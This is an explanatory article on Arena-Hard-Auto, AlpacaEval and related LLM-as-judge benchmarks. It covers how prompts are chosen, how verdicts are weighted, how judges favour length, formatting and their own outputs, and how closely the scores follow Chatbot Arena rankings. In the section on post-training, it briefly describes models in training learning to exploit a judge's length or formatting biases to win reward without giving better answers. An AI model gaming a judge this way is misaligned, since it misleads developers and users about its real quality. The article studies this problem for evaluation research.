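# Arena-Hard-Auto and similar benchmarks: automatic imitation of arena votes, and its length and style biases

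## Human arena votes and the models used to imitate them

Arena-Hard-Auto is a chatbot benchmark that estimates how a model would fare in a public vote without holding one. In place of voters, a large language model (LLM) compares two answers to the same prompt, one from the model under test and one from a fixed baseline model, and decides which is better. The benchmark first appeared in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the voting site Chatbot Arena. The most similar benchmark, Stanford's AlpacaEval, works on the same principle. Both are cheap to run, and in 2024 LMSYS put the cost of testing one model at $25 for its own benchmark and $10 for AlpacaEval. Both also rely on a judge that may favor long or heavily formatted answers. Human voters share some of that preference, so it is unclear how much of the judge's preference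 is error.

### How an arena ranks models

An arena is a public site where people compare two models' answers and vote. In Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt, two models answer side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie, or chooses "both are bad". The site hides the models' names until the visitor votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are revealed do not affect the ranking.

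The site opened as Chatbot Arena in spring 2023 under LMSYS, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes as a collaboration involving five universities, including Berkeley and Stanford. In September 2024, LMSYS announced that it was moving the project to its own site under the name LMArena (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024), and in January 2026 it became Arena. Most of the research on imitating its votes dates from when it was called Chatbot Arena. By June 2026, Arena reported more than 82 million total votes and over 10 million monthly users.

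Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that sets out the site's method, chose comparisons over grades. They reasoned that thousands of strangers would never share one grading rubric, but anyone can say which of two answers they like better. Later evidence supports them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, so people had become harder to please. But they went on ranking the models as before. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

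The votes arrive as a heap of wins and losses, and some pairs of models have hardly met. To get a single list out of this, the site fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical tool from 1952 that gives each competitor one number for its strength, written β. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1+exp(−(βA−βB)))

Suppose A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against a third model, C. Odds of 75 to 25 correspond to a score gap of ln 3, about 1.10, and odds of 60 to 40 to a gap of ln 1.5, about 0.41. Only gaps matter, so C's score can be set to zero, which puts B at 0.41 and A at 1.50. The formula then predicts that A would win about 82% of votes against C, although nobody has compared the two.

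Real votes never fit together this neatly. A might do worse against C than its record against B would suggest. The fitting procedure, a logistic regression, therefore looks for the set of strengths that makes all the recorded votes together as probable as possible. The site also shows some pairs more often than others, and Chiang and colleagues correct for that by giving more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs. The order of the fitted strengths is the arena ranking. (Older papers often speak of "Elo scores", after the chess rating system that the method resembles.)

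Each strength estimate has a confidence interval, which is wide for a model with few votes. Since November 2025, Arena has shown the best and worst rank that the intervals allow beside each model's rank. Neighbouring models on the list are often tied for practical purposes, so the Arena order is not an exact standard for checking an automatic benchmark.

Another advantage of a regression is that it can include extra terms. When Arena began counting votes from a new type of session in 2026, it noticed that people there favoured the answer on the left. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added a term to the regression to keep this preference from affecting the models' estimated strengths. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang had earlier used the same method, called style control, to adjust for the length and formatting of answers.

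The arena ranking summarises what a self-selected public preferred on prompts of its own choosing, and it doesn't measure truth. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, call it a "silver standard" and note that internet users may attend to surface features over things that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy. They still try to approximate it because no larger public record of human judgments exists. Arena-Hard-Auto's designers made the same choice.

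### Why developers want a substitute

Votes take time to collect. Chiang and colleagues report that in early 2024 the site gathered 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day across all its models, and that the average model had about 8,000 votes. A new model would have needed four to eight days to reach 8,000 votes even if it had appeared in every battle, and it took longer in practice because the battles were spread across some fifty other models as well.

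The site is far busier now. Arena also tests unreleased models for their developers under codenames, so a company with a finished candidate can get human votes on it before launch. The company cannot sensibly get votes on every model that comes before the finished candidate. A training run produces a series of checkpoints, saved copies of the model at successive stages, and a team usually tries many runs with different data and settings. Most of these models are of no interest to the public, some are bad, and the team wants to know within a day which one to continue with.

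Arena votes also can't be repeated under the same conditions. The visitors and their prompts change from week to week, so a small gap between checkpoints tested at different times may reflect only that change. An automatic benchmark holds the prompts, the baseline model and the judge fixed. Dubois and colleagues state that the cost of live human evaluation rules out using the arena for model development. At the launch of Arena-Hard-Auto, LMSYS listed the cost of evaluating one model as $25, compared with "Very High" for the arena, and expected developers to use the benchmark to distinguish between their checkpoints.

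### The LLM judge

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to compare two answers and say which is better. A verdict is its decision on one pair of answers shown in one order. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic study of LLM judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had judges compare pairs and also grade single answers, sometimes with a reference solution to grade against. Their main finding was that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agree with one another.

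That figure did a lot to make automatic judging respectable, but it settles less than it seems to. Two people who disagree about an answer may do so for unrelated reasons, and over thousands of votes many such differences cancel. A judge's disagreements with people need not cancel. If most of them lean the same way, towards the longer answer for instance, then a judge with 80% agreement will still push every long-winded model up the list. So the kind of error matters at least as much as the rate, and Zheng and colleagues went looking for the kinds. Researchers since then have mostly worked from a similar list:

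- *Position bias* is a tendency to favour an answer for its place in the order. Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders, and GPT-4 stuck to its verdict in 65% of cases, Claude-v1 in only 24%.
- *Length bias* is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content warrants. When the researchers padded answers by restating a list without adding any information, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher about 91% of the time, GPT-4 about 9%.
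- *Formatting bias* is the same sort of preference for headers, bold text and lists. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that it could hurt models whose training text contained little markdown, the notation that chatbots use to produce such formatting.
- *Self-preference*, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) singles out as a direct threat to the validity of such evaluations, is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models.

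The evidence that models favour their own answers was weak at first. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and Zheng and colleagues declined to draw a conclusion.

A simple remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers. Newer judges still need it. In tests for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judge models, the judges on average favoured the first answer on every criterion and in every language. Length and formatting are harder to deal with because an experimenter cannot swap them between answers. A long answer is often long because it contains more, so shortening it usually changes its quality too.

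### From MT-Bench to Arena-Hard-Auto

The same 2023 paper introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that the researchers wrote by hand, each with a follow-up. There are ten questions in each of eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding. MT-Bench was quick to run and became widely used, but it was small, and as models improved it could no longer tell the good ones apart. When LMSYS looked at 20 leading models in April 2024, MT-Bench could separate only 22.6% of the possible pairs with statistical confidence.

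AlpacaEval, also from 2023, began as an in-house benchmark for Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. It uses 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into Alpaca's public demo. For each instruction, a GPT-4-based judge compares the tested model's answer with a baseline model's and outputs the probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The designers randomised the order of the answers to deal with position bias. They deliberately did not correct for length, because humans in their data also tended to prefer longer answers, so a judge with the same preference seemed to be working correctly.

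This was a defensible decision for a private development tool. Then AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, which gave developers a reason to raise their scores. Dubois and colleagues, some of whom had built the original, concluded that AI systems could exploit the judge's biases in ways that human biases would probably not have allowed. Their 2024 length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were the same length.

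Arena-Hard-Auto followed within weeks. LMSYS drew difficult prompts from the arena's own logs, whereas MT-Bench had used invented questions and AlpacaEval a stand-in for real traffic. It also used the arena's Bradley–Terry model for scoring. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2025), several of whom had designed the arena, later described the method in full in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks*. Of the three benchmarks, Arena-Hard-Auto is the closest copy of the arena, and the main difference is that it has no human voters. At first it had no correction for length. LMSYS plotted score against length, saw no strong relation by eye, and listed verbosity among the limitations.

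### Where the scores get used

How developers use these scores depends on how they make a chatbot. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. The resulting model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. Later training stages, together called post-training, turn the model into an assistant. Most of the models that people compare on these benchmarks differ in post-training at least as much as in anything else.

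One stage is supervised fine-tuning. The developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or by a stronger model, and train their own model to reproduce those answers. Another stage is preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people would choose, then train the chatbot to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot so that the preferred answer in each pair becomes more probable and the rejected one less so, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.

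An LLM judge is much cheaper than a person, so the same sort of judge may mark the better answer in each training pair and later score the finished model. If the judge favors padded answers, the training will teach padding and the benchmark will reward it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes this danger for judges that serve as reward models, where the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's biases without getting better at answering. A milder version occurs even without a judge in training, when a developer keeps whichever checkpoint scores highest and so selects for whatever the judge favors.

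If a judge favours long answers exactly as much as arena voters do, its bias is inherited, and a model that exploits it will do just as well on the arena. If the judge favours them more than voters do, the bias is amplified, and the benchmark will overstate that model's arena rank. In the *PRIMEAPE* tests, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than human annotators did and Llama-3.3-70B by 9.9 points more, while two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them by about 2 points less. A stronger length bias than the public's is therefore common but not inherent in the method, so it has to be measured for each judge. For Arena-Hard-Auto, it remains to be established whether the judges reproduce or amplify voters' style preferences, and whether a statistical correction can remove any excess without also removing credit that longer answers deserve.

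## How Arena-Hard-Auto picks its prompts and scores a model

Arena-Hard-Auto uses a language model first to choose the prompts and then to judge the answers, so a model's preferences can affect the score at either stage. The first stage, which Li and colleagues call BenchBuilder, turns a large log of chatbot conversations into a small set of hard prompts without human editors. They wanted a process cheap enough to repeat on fresh logs, because fixed questions tend to leak into the training data of later models. They put the cost of one run over 200,000 prompts at about $500, while GPQA, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions from subject experts, cost more than $120,000.

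### From 200,000 prompts to 500

The researchers started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and anything not in English. An embedding model then converted each remaining prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar subjects, and a clustering algorithm sorted the prompts into about 4,000 topics. Sampling evenly across topics keeps the most popular requests from filling the benchmark.

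Next, GPT-4-Turbo marked each prompt against seven yes-or-no criteria:

- *Specificity*: the prompt asks for a well-defined output.
- *Domain knowledge*: a good answer needs mastery of some field.
- *Complexity*: the task has several parts or levels.
- *Problem-solving*: the model has to analyse a problem and work out a solution, beyond reciting facts.
- *Creativity*: the task calls for a new idea or approach.
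- *Technical accuracy*: the answer has to be correct and precise.
- *Real-world application*: the task relates to practical use.

A prompt's quality score is the number of criteria it meets. "Yo, what up my brother" scores 0. A question about who was US president in 1975 scores 4, since it is specific, needs knowledge, has an exact answer and relates to the real world. A physics exercise about an accelerating aeroplane scores 6, meeting every criterion except creativity. A request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video scores 7.

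BenchBuilder discards every prompt that scores below 6 and every topic whose prompts average below 5. More than 500 topics passed. The researchers picked 250 of them at random and took two prompts from each to make the 500 prompts of version 0.1. Arena's post on the first release gives the topic cut-off as 6, which would have removed both the aeroplane exercise, whose topic has a mean of 5.0, and the face-counting request, whose topic has a mean of 5.5.

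The filter is strict. When the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo scored a sample of 75,000 arena prompts, 17.9% got six or more and only 0.2% met all seven criteria.

Li and colleagues checked the marking on 200 prompts by comparing GPT-4-Turbo's marks with the majority vote of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The marks matched 85.6% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo therefore applies the criteria much as other models do, but nobody checked whether people would apply them the same way.

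To test whether a prompt's quality score predicts how well it separates strong models from weak ones, the researchers sampled 50 prompts at each score and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers of a strong and a weak model. GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70B more often on prompts with higher scores, and the same pattern held for Claude 3 Sonnet against the smaller Haiku and for Mistral Large against Mixtral. This is plausible, since almost any chatbot can handle a simple prompt such as a greeting.

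### What the filter gains, and its technical tilt

Li and colleagues also ranked 20 models on the 500 selected prompts and on two sets of 500 prompts drawn at random from arena traffic. They measured agreement with the arena, which rises when the benchmark and the arena confidently put a pair of models in the same order and falls when they confidently disagree. Agreement was 84.2% for the selected prompts and 57.5% and 66.1% for the random sets. The judge compared each pair of answers only once in this test, with the baseline's answer first, so any position bias remained in the results, but the comparison between sets is still fair because all three were judged this way. The random sets differ by almost nine points, so agreement depends partly on which prompts are drawn, but selection raised it by 18 to 27 points.

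The random prompts did worse even though they resemble ordinary arena traffic more closely than the selected ones do. Noise explains little of the difference, since the random sets separated about 75% of the model pairs with statistical confidence, compared with 80.5% for the selected set. However, they put the models in a noticeably different order from the arena's. One possible explanation, which Li and colleagues did not test, is that both answers to an easy prompt are usually adequate, so the judge decides based on presentation, where its preferences may differ from the voters'.

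The gain also appeared with a different prompt collection and a different marking model. The researchers ran BenchBuilder on 150,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and built a 250-prompt benchmark called Wild-Hard-Auto. Its agreement with the arena was 88.6%, against 36.4% for 250 random WildChat prompts. They also replaced GPT-4-Turbo with Llama-3-70B as the marker, which cuts the cost of a run to about $45. The resulting Llama-Hard-Auto reached 86.0%, against 55.8% and 58.1% for random sets, but this test covered only ten models.

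The filter narrows the range of prompts in the benchmark. A selected prompt can miss only one of the seven criteria, so it must meet at least two of these three: domain knowledge, problem-solving and technical accuracy. Requests for a love poem or for advice on a quarrel will rarely qualify. High-scoring topics include game development and mathematical proofs, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" is among the low-scoring ones. In the sample of 75,000 arena prompts, only 34.9% called for problem-solving and 39.0% for technical accuracy, so the benchmark is very different from what most visitors ask. Li and colleagues acknowledge this skew. A model that writes good code but holds dull conversations may do better on the benchmark than with the arena's voters.

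LMSYS added a hard prompts category to the arena a month after the benchmark's launch, as described in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024). The category ranks models by human votes on prompts selected by a similar pipeline, so it is a closer human counterpart to Arena-Hard-Auto than the full arena ranking is.

### How the judge reaches a verdict

In version 0.1, the judge is GPT-4-Turbo and the baseline model is GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The model under test answers each prompt once. The default settings in Ecosyste.ms' copy of the *Arena-Hard-Auto* documentation limit each answer to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

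The judge then receives the prompt, both answers and fixed instructions. It must first write its own answer, then compare the two answers with it and correct any mistakes it finds. Next it considers whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise. The instructions define concise as "clear and not verbose or excessive", and they count a request for clarification as more helpful than a guess when the prompt is ambiguous. The judge then considers creativity "when needed" and looks for important information missing from the answers. The demand for concision favors shorter answers by counting against padding, while the search for missing information favors longer ones because it can only count against an answer that leaves something out.

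Making the judge solve the problem first should help it detect wrong answers, but the safeguard is weakened because both candidate answers are already in the judge's input when it writes its own.

One of the paper's printed examples shows the judge missing an error that anyone can find by counting beats. The prompt asks for a folk melody in ABC notation, a way of writing music as plain text. The judge composed its own tune, praised GPT-4's melody for its traditional structure, called GPT-3.5-Turbo's more basic, and found no significant mistakes in either. Both melodies are marked as having four beats to the bar, but GPT-4's bars contain two and GPT-3.5-Turbo's contain three. The judge may still have been right that GPT-4's tune was slightly better.

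The judge must end with one of five verdicts: the first answer is significantly better than the second, slightly better, about equal, slightly worse, or significantly worse. It then judges the same answers in the opposite order, so each model receives 1,000 verdicts across the 500 prompts. Li and colleagues give the cost as $20 per model, or two cents per verdict.

### From verdicts to a score

Arena-Hard-Auto's judge records how clearly one answer beat the other, which Arena voters cannot do. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), a strong preference counts as three wins, a slight preference as one, and a tie as half a win. Li and colleagues wanted large losses to count more so that the models' scores would be further apart.

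Suppose that on one prompt the tested model wins strongly when the judge sees its answer first and loses slightly when the judge sees it second. A plain count gives one win out of two, while the official rule gives three wins out of four. As a compromise, Yorke spaced the five verdicts evenly in her own analysis, from 0 for a strong loss to 1 for a strong win, so a slight loss is worth 0.25.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
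|---|---|---|
| Plain count of wins | 1 / (1 + 1) | 50% |
| Evenly spaced verdicts | (1 + 0.25) / 2 | 62.5% |
| Official weighting | 3 / (3 + 1) | 75% |

The weighting also means that a model can win most of its comparisons and still score well below the baseline's 50%. A model that wins 60 of 100 comparisons slightly and loses the other 40 badly has 60 weighted wins out of 180, or 33%. The published figure is usually called a win rate, but it is a share of weighted wins.

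Style can therefore affect the score even when it doesn't change the winner. If headings and greater length turn a slight preference into a strong one, the win counts three times as much. Measuring only how often the judge and human voters pick the same winner would miss this effect.

Real judgments show how much the weighting matters. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* database entry contains version 0.1 judgments for 72 models and scores each prompt in steps of one eighth, consistent with averaging two evenly spaced verdicts. OpenAI's o1-mini averages 0.79 on that scale, but scored 92.0 on the benchmark's own leaderboard of November 2024, before style control. The ranking also changes slightly. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is third on the leaderboard and fifth in the Stanford list, although the models that overtook it were within the margin of error.

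The next step is the Bradley–Terry fit. Every comparison involves the same baseline, so the fit has much less to do here than on the arena, with its many different pairings. If w is a model's share of the weighted wins, the strengths that fit best satisfy

β(model) − β(baseline) = ln(w / (1 − w))

and converting this gap back into a probability of winning returns w, so the 75% in the example above stays 75%. The regression makes a real difference only once style control adds further terms to it.

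Arena-Hard-Auto doesn't compare tested models with each other directly. It compares each one with a baseline and assumes that the model that beats the baseline by more is better. This could fail if two models beat it for different reasons, so the choice of baseline matters. The baseline, GPT-4-0314, wrote 423 tokens per answer on average, and every model above it on the leaderboard wrote more. A judge biased towards longer answers would therefore have favoured all of them over the baseline. This doesn't prove that length raised their scores, because newer models may be both better and wordier.

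Finally, the benchmark estimates a confidence interval by bootstrapping. It draws comparisons at random from the existing set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the scores. In their analysis, Li and colleagues did this 100 times and used the spread of the results as a 95% interval. Near the middle of the leaderboard, the interval extends about 2.5 points either side of the score. Claude 3 Opus at 60.4 and Gemma-2-27B at 57.5 have overlapping intervals, so the benchmark does not confidently separate them. The baseline is fixed at 50.0 and has no interval. The bootstrap reuses the judge's existing verdicts, so it does not directly measure how much they would change if the judge ran again.

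### Version 2.0

By November 2024, the top scores on the first version were nearing the maximum. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview both scored above 90 against a baseline that was more than a year and a half old. Version 2.0 followed in 2025 with new prompts, baselines and judges.

It has 750 prompts, with 500 in the hard set and 250 in a new creative writing category. Yorke worked with all 500 hard prompts and counted 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics, though some papers, including *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), describe the two groups as equal. The hard set is thus even more technical than version 0.1. Each category has its own baseline model, whose score is fixed at 50.0. According to the appendix of *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the baseline is OpenAI's o3-mini for hard prompts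 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative ones. The judging instructions, the two orders and the threefold weighting are unchanged.

Yorke reports that, according to the repository's documentation, the official setup uses a Gemini 2.5 judge with style control, and people who use OpenAI's interface may choose GPT-4.1 instead. The code, however, defaults to GPT-4.1, so a developer who doesn't change the settings will get scores from the alternative judge. Cost may also lead people to use GPT-4.1. When Yorke tried Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, she had to stop after 129 prompts because the run had exceeded its cost and rate limits.

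The choice of judge can change the ranking. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on training reward models, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge and argues that GPT-4.1 strongly favours OpenAI's models. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the top seven models all came from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only slightly above GPT-4.1-mini. On the human arena in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 1st and GPT-4.1-mini 34th. The prompts could explain some of this discrepancy, since the arena covers much more than code and mathematics, but a difference of 33 places is hard to explain that way, and self-preference is a reasonable suspicion. Running the same comparison with Gemini as judge would show how much of the discrepancy comes from the judge, and whether Gemini also favours Google's models.

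*RLBFF* uses the official judge but departs from the official configuration by leaving out style control, on the grounds that the method of calculation makes the reported scores impossible to reproduce. *SPARD* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, departs further from that configuration. Under the name Arena-Hard V2.0, it reports win rates on the creative-writing prompts alone, with GPT-4o as the judge and OpenAI's o1 as the baseline. It also cites a 98.6% correlation with human rankings, which Li and colleagues had measured on version 0.1 with a different judge and different prompts. Arena-Hard scores can be compared only when each is reported with its judge, baseline, prompt set and style setting.

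Version 2.0 appears to be the latest. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* collection lists the benchmark's data as last updated on 1 May 2025. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, August 2026), a software framework that runs several of these benchmarks, supports only versions 0.1 and 2.0, and Yorke was still using 2.0 in October 2026.

EvalScope, a general-purpose testing toolkit, still runs the first version, 0.1, with the original judge and baseline, and does not support style control. This keeps new scores comparable with old ones as long as the judge remains available. Lushtaku and colleagues point out that companies can update or retire closed models without notice, after which nobody can reproduce the earlier results.

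### AlpacaEval and the offshoots

AlpacaEval has a simpler design. Its instructions were not filtered for difficulty, and it makes only one comparison per prompt. Its judge outputs probabilities, so a narrow preference moves the average less than a clear one without extra weighting. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4-Turbo's answers as the baseline.

| | Arena-Hard-Auto 0.1 | Arena-Hard-Auto 2.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
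|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500, mostly technical | 500 coding and mathematics, 250 creative writing | 805 general instructions |
| Baseline model | GPT-4-0314 | o3-mini (hard), Gemini 2.0 Flash (creative) | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Judge | GPT-4-Turbo | Gemini 2.5, or GPT-4.1 as the alternative | GPT-4-based |
| Comparisons per prompt | Two, one in each order | Two, one in each order | One, in random order |
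| Judge's output | Five-level verdict | Five-level verdict | Probability |
| Correction for style | Optional since 2024 | Part of the official configuration | Length control |

Arena-Hard-Auto costs more per model than AlpacaEval, but its prompts are harder, and it includes a written justification for every verdict and a direct check on position bias. AlpacaEval covers a wider range of everyday requests.

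Other researchers have reused parts of Arena-Hard-Auto separately. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a variant of direct preference optimisation, borrows the judging instructions for its own tests. Lushtaku and colleagues keep the prompts and replace the judging. Their default judge gives each answer a mark out of ten, and a logistic formula turns the difference d into a probability of winning:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3d))

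A lead of three marks gives 71%. Using one method for every benchmark makes it easier to isolate the judge's effect, but Lushtaku and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting scores are not comparable with the published leaderboards.

The largest family of offshoots is multilingual. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) describes the first m-ArenaHard, which translated the version 0.1 prompts into 22 languages, making 23 with English. Its successor, m-ArenaHard v2.0, did the same for 498 of the version 2.0 prompts. *The Art of Asking* (2025) added further languages by the same method, while *Tower+* (2025), a paper on translation models, used only five. *CroCo* (2026) reports AlpacaEval-style length-controlled win rates on m-ArenaHard 2.1, whose number refers to the multilingual series and not to a newer version of Arena-Hard-Auto.

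These benchmarks differ more in their scoring than in their prompts. *mR3* (2025) uses GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and *The Art of Asking* uses GPT-4.1. Baselines vary even more. *CroCo* compares its models with versions of Google's Gemma 3, while *Language Chain in Alignment* compares each model with its own earlier state after supervised fine-tuning. *Language Chain in Alignment* reports a win rate of 68.81% in Korean for a tuned Llama-3-8B. This shows that the tuning improved the model as scored by the judge, but it doesn't measure how the model compares with GPT-4 or o3-mini.

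Translation also doesn't change which questions are asked. BenchBuilder discarded every non-English prompt before the marking began, so the Korean version of m-ArenaHard tests how well a model answers, in Korean, the technical questions that English-speaking arena visitors asked.

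## How closely the scores follow the arena ranking

Arena-Hard-Auto can stand in for votes only if it ranks models in roughly the order that voters would. Li and colleagues tested this on 20 models, using the arena's English-language ranking of 13 April 2024 as the reference. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and much of the evidence concerns how many of those pairs the benchmark puts in the same order as the arena, and with what statistical confidence.

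### Measuring the fit

*Separability* is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. It measures how often a benchmark clearly distinguishes two models, whether or not it ranks them correctly.

*Agreement with confidence intervals*, called agreement from here on, compares the benchmark's confident orderings of model pairs with the arena's. A pair scores +1 if the benchmark and the arena confidently put the two models in the same order, −1 if they confidently put them in opposite orders, and 0 if the benchmark does not confidently order them. Agreement is the average score over all pairs. If eight out of ten pairs confidently agree, one confidently disagrees and one is unresolved, agreement is (8 − 1 + 0) / 10 = 0.7.

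This definition has two published versions. In its launch post, LMSYS counted only pairs that the arena can separate. Li and colleagues later described an average over all pairs, with a 0 for any pair that either the benchmark or the arena cannot separate. Their figures fit only the launch version. The arena separated 85.8% of the pairs, so no benchmark could score above 85.8% under the later definition, yet they report 90.9% for Arena-Hard-Auto. They therefore probably averaged over only the 163 pairs that the arena could separate.

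*Spearman correlation* ignores confidence and compares the two orders directly:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and a complete reversal gives −1. Swapping two neighbours lowers the coefficient by the same amount whether they are practically tied or far apart in strength. A similar measure, *Kendall's tau*, is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order.

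The *pair-rank Brier score* measures how well a benchmark predicts which of two models ranks lower in the arena. The spread of a model's bootstrapped scores gives a probability that it ranks below another model. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the arena result (1 if the model ranks below the other, 0 if not), averaged over all pairs. A prediction of 0.9 scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while a prediction of 0.6 scores 0.16 or 0.36. Lower is better, and a benchmark that gave every pair a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25.

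### The 2024 validation

| | Arena-Hard-Auto | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Spearman correlation | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| Kendall's tau | 80.0% | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| Brier score | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The arena ranking in this comparison had no style control. LMSYS had reported slightly different figures at launch, with an agreement of 89.1% and a Spearman correlation of 94.1%.

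MT-Bench shows why Li and colleagues wanted more than a rank correlation. Its Spearman correlation is only about three points below Arena-Hard-Auto's, but its agreement is 64 points lower. It separated just 43 of the 190 model pairs, so its agreement could hardly have exceeded 26% even if it had ordered all 43 correctly. Its low score therefore comes from leaving most pairs unseparated, and it made few confident errors. The Brier score penalizes unseparated pairs less and puts MT-Bench ahead of AlpacaEval, whose predictions were more often confident and wrong. But because MT-Bench rarely separates two models, it gives little help to a developer choosing between checkpoints.

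Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval ordered the models almost equally well, so Arena-Hard-Auto's lead is smaller than the agreement figures suggest. If there were no ties, a tau of 80.0% means that Arena-Hard-Auto reversed 19 of the 190 pairs, and AlpacaEval's 77.9% means that it reversed 21. Arena-Hard-Auto's advantage was mainly in giving confident rankings for the right pairs.

LMSYS also compared Arena-Hard-Auto with 20,000 human votes, drawn at random from battles among the 20 models and scored as if they were a benchmark. The votes had a Brier score of 0.08, against 0.07 for Arena-Hard-Auto. For these models, automatic runs at $25 per model predicted the arena's order about as well as 20,000 votes did.

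### Where 98.6% comes from

People usually quote a figure of 98.6% for Arena-Hard-Auto, which is higher than anything in the table. Li and colleagues obtained it by changing the reference to the arena's hard-prompt category. For the same 20 models, this raised agreement from 90.9% to 98.6%. The Spearman correlation rose to 96.7% and Kendall's tau to 87.4%, which means 12 reversed pairs instead of 19.

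The abstract calls the 98.6% a correlation, but in this comparison it is the agreement score. (The paper does report a Spearman correlation of 98.6%, but only with style control applied to both rankings.)

Part of the rise in agreement could come from how agreement is calculated. A category with fewer votes has wider confidence intervals, so the arena separates fewer pairs, and the close pairs drop out of the average. But Spearman and tau use every pair and also improved, so the better match is probably real. This suggests that some of the original mismatch came from the prompts and would have remained even with a perfect judge. A developer who cares about hard, mostly technical requests can reasonably use the 98.6% figure, but 90.9% is the relevant one for a model's place in the overall arena.

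### The choice of judge

All of these results depend on GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Li and colleagues repeated the test with three other judges and with an ensemble that combined the verdicts of GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, again comparing the scores with the overall English ranking.

| Judge | Agreement | Separability | Spearman | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 90.9% | 87.4% | 93.2% | 0.069 |
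| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.8% | 82.1% | 95.2% | 0.064 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.7% | 83.7% | 77.0% | 0.170 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.6% | 81.6% | 70.5% | 0.196 |
| GPT-4-Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% | 0.065 |

Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B separated about as many pairs as Gemini did, but were wrong about them much more often. A developer could not have detected these errors from the confidence intervals alone.

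Claude 3 Opus scored poorly for a model that was strong at the time, possibly because the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, favored its own answers. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4-Turbo with Claude as the judge, the three Claude 3 models gained between 11 and 17 points. However, two models outside the Claude family also gained, Yi-34B-Chat by 23.5 points and GPT-3.5 by 9.9, and Claude still scored one version of GPT-4-Turbo above itself.

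LMSYS read the cases where the two judges differed and found that Claude was more lenient. It was reluctant to call an answer "significantly better", and it sometimes missed small errors in code and mathematics or treated them as minor, while GPT-4-Turbo penalised them heavily. Since a strong preference counts as three wins, a lenient judge gives weak models fewer of these heavily weighted losses. This would raise the scores at the bottom of the table even if the judge favoured no particular model. Leniency alone would not explain why GPT-4-0613 lost 7.3 points and fell below GPT-3.5.

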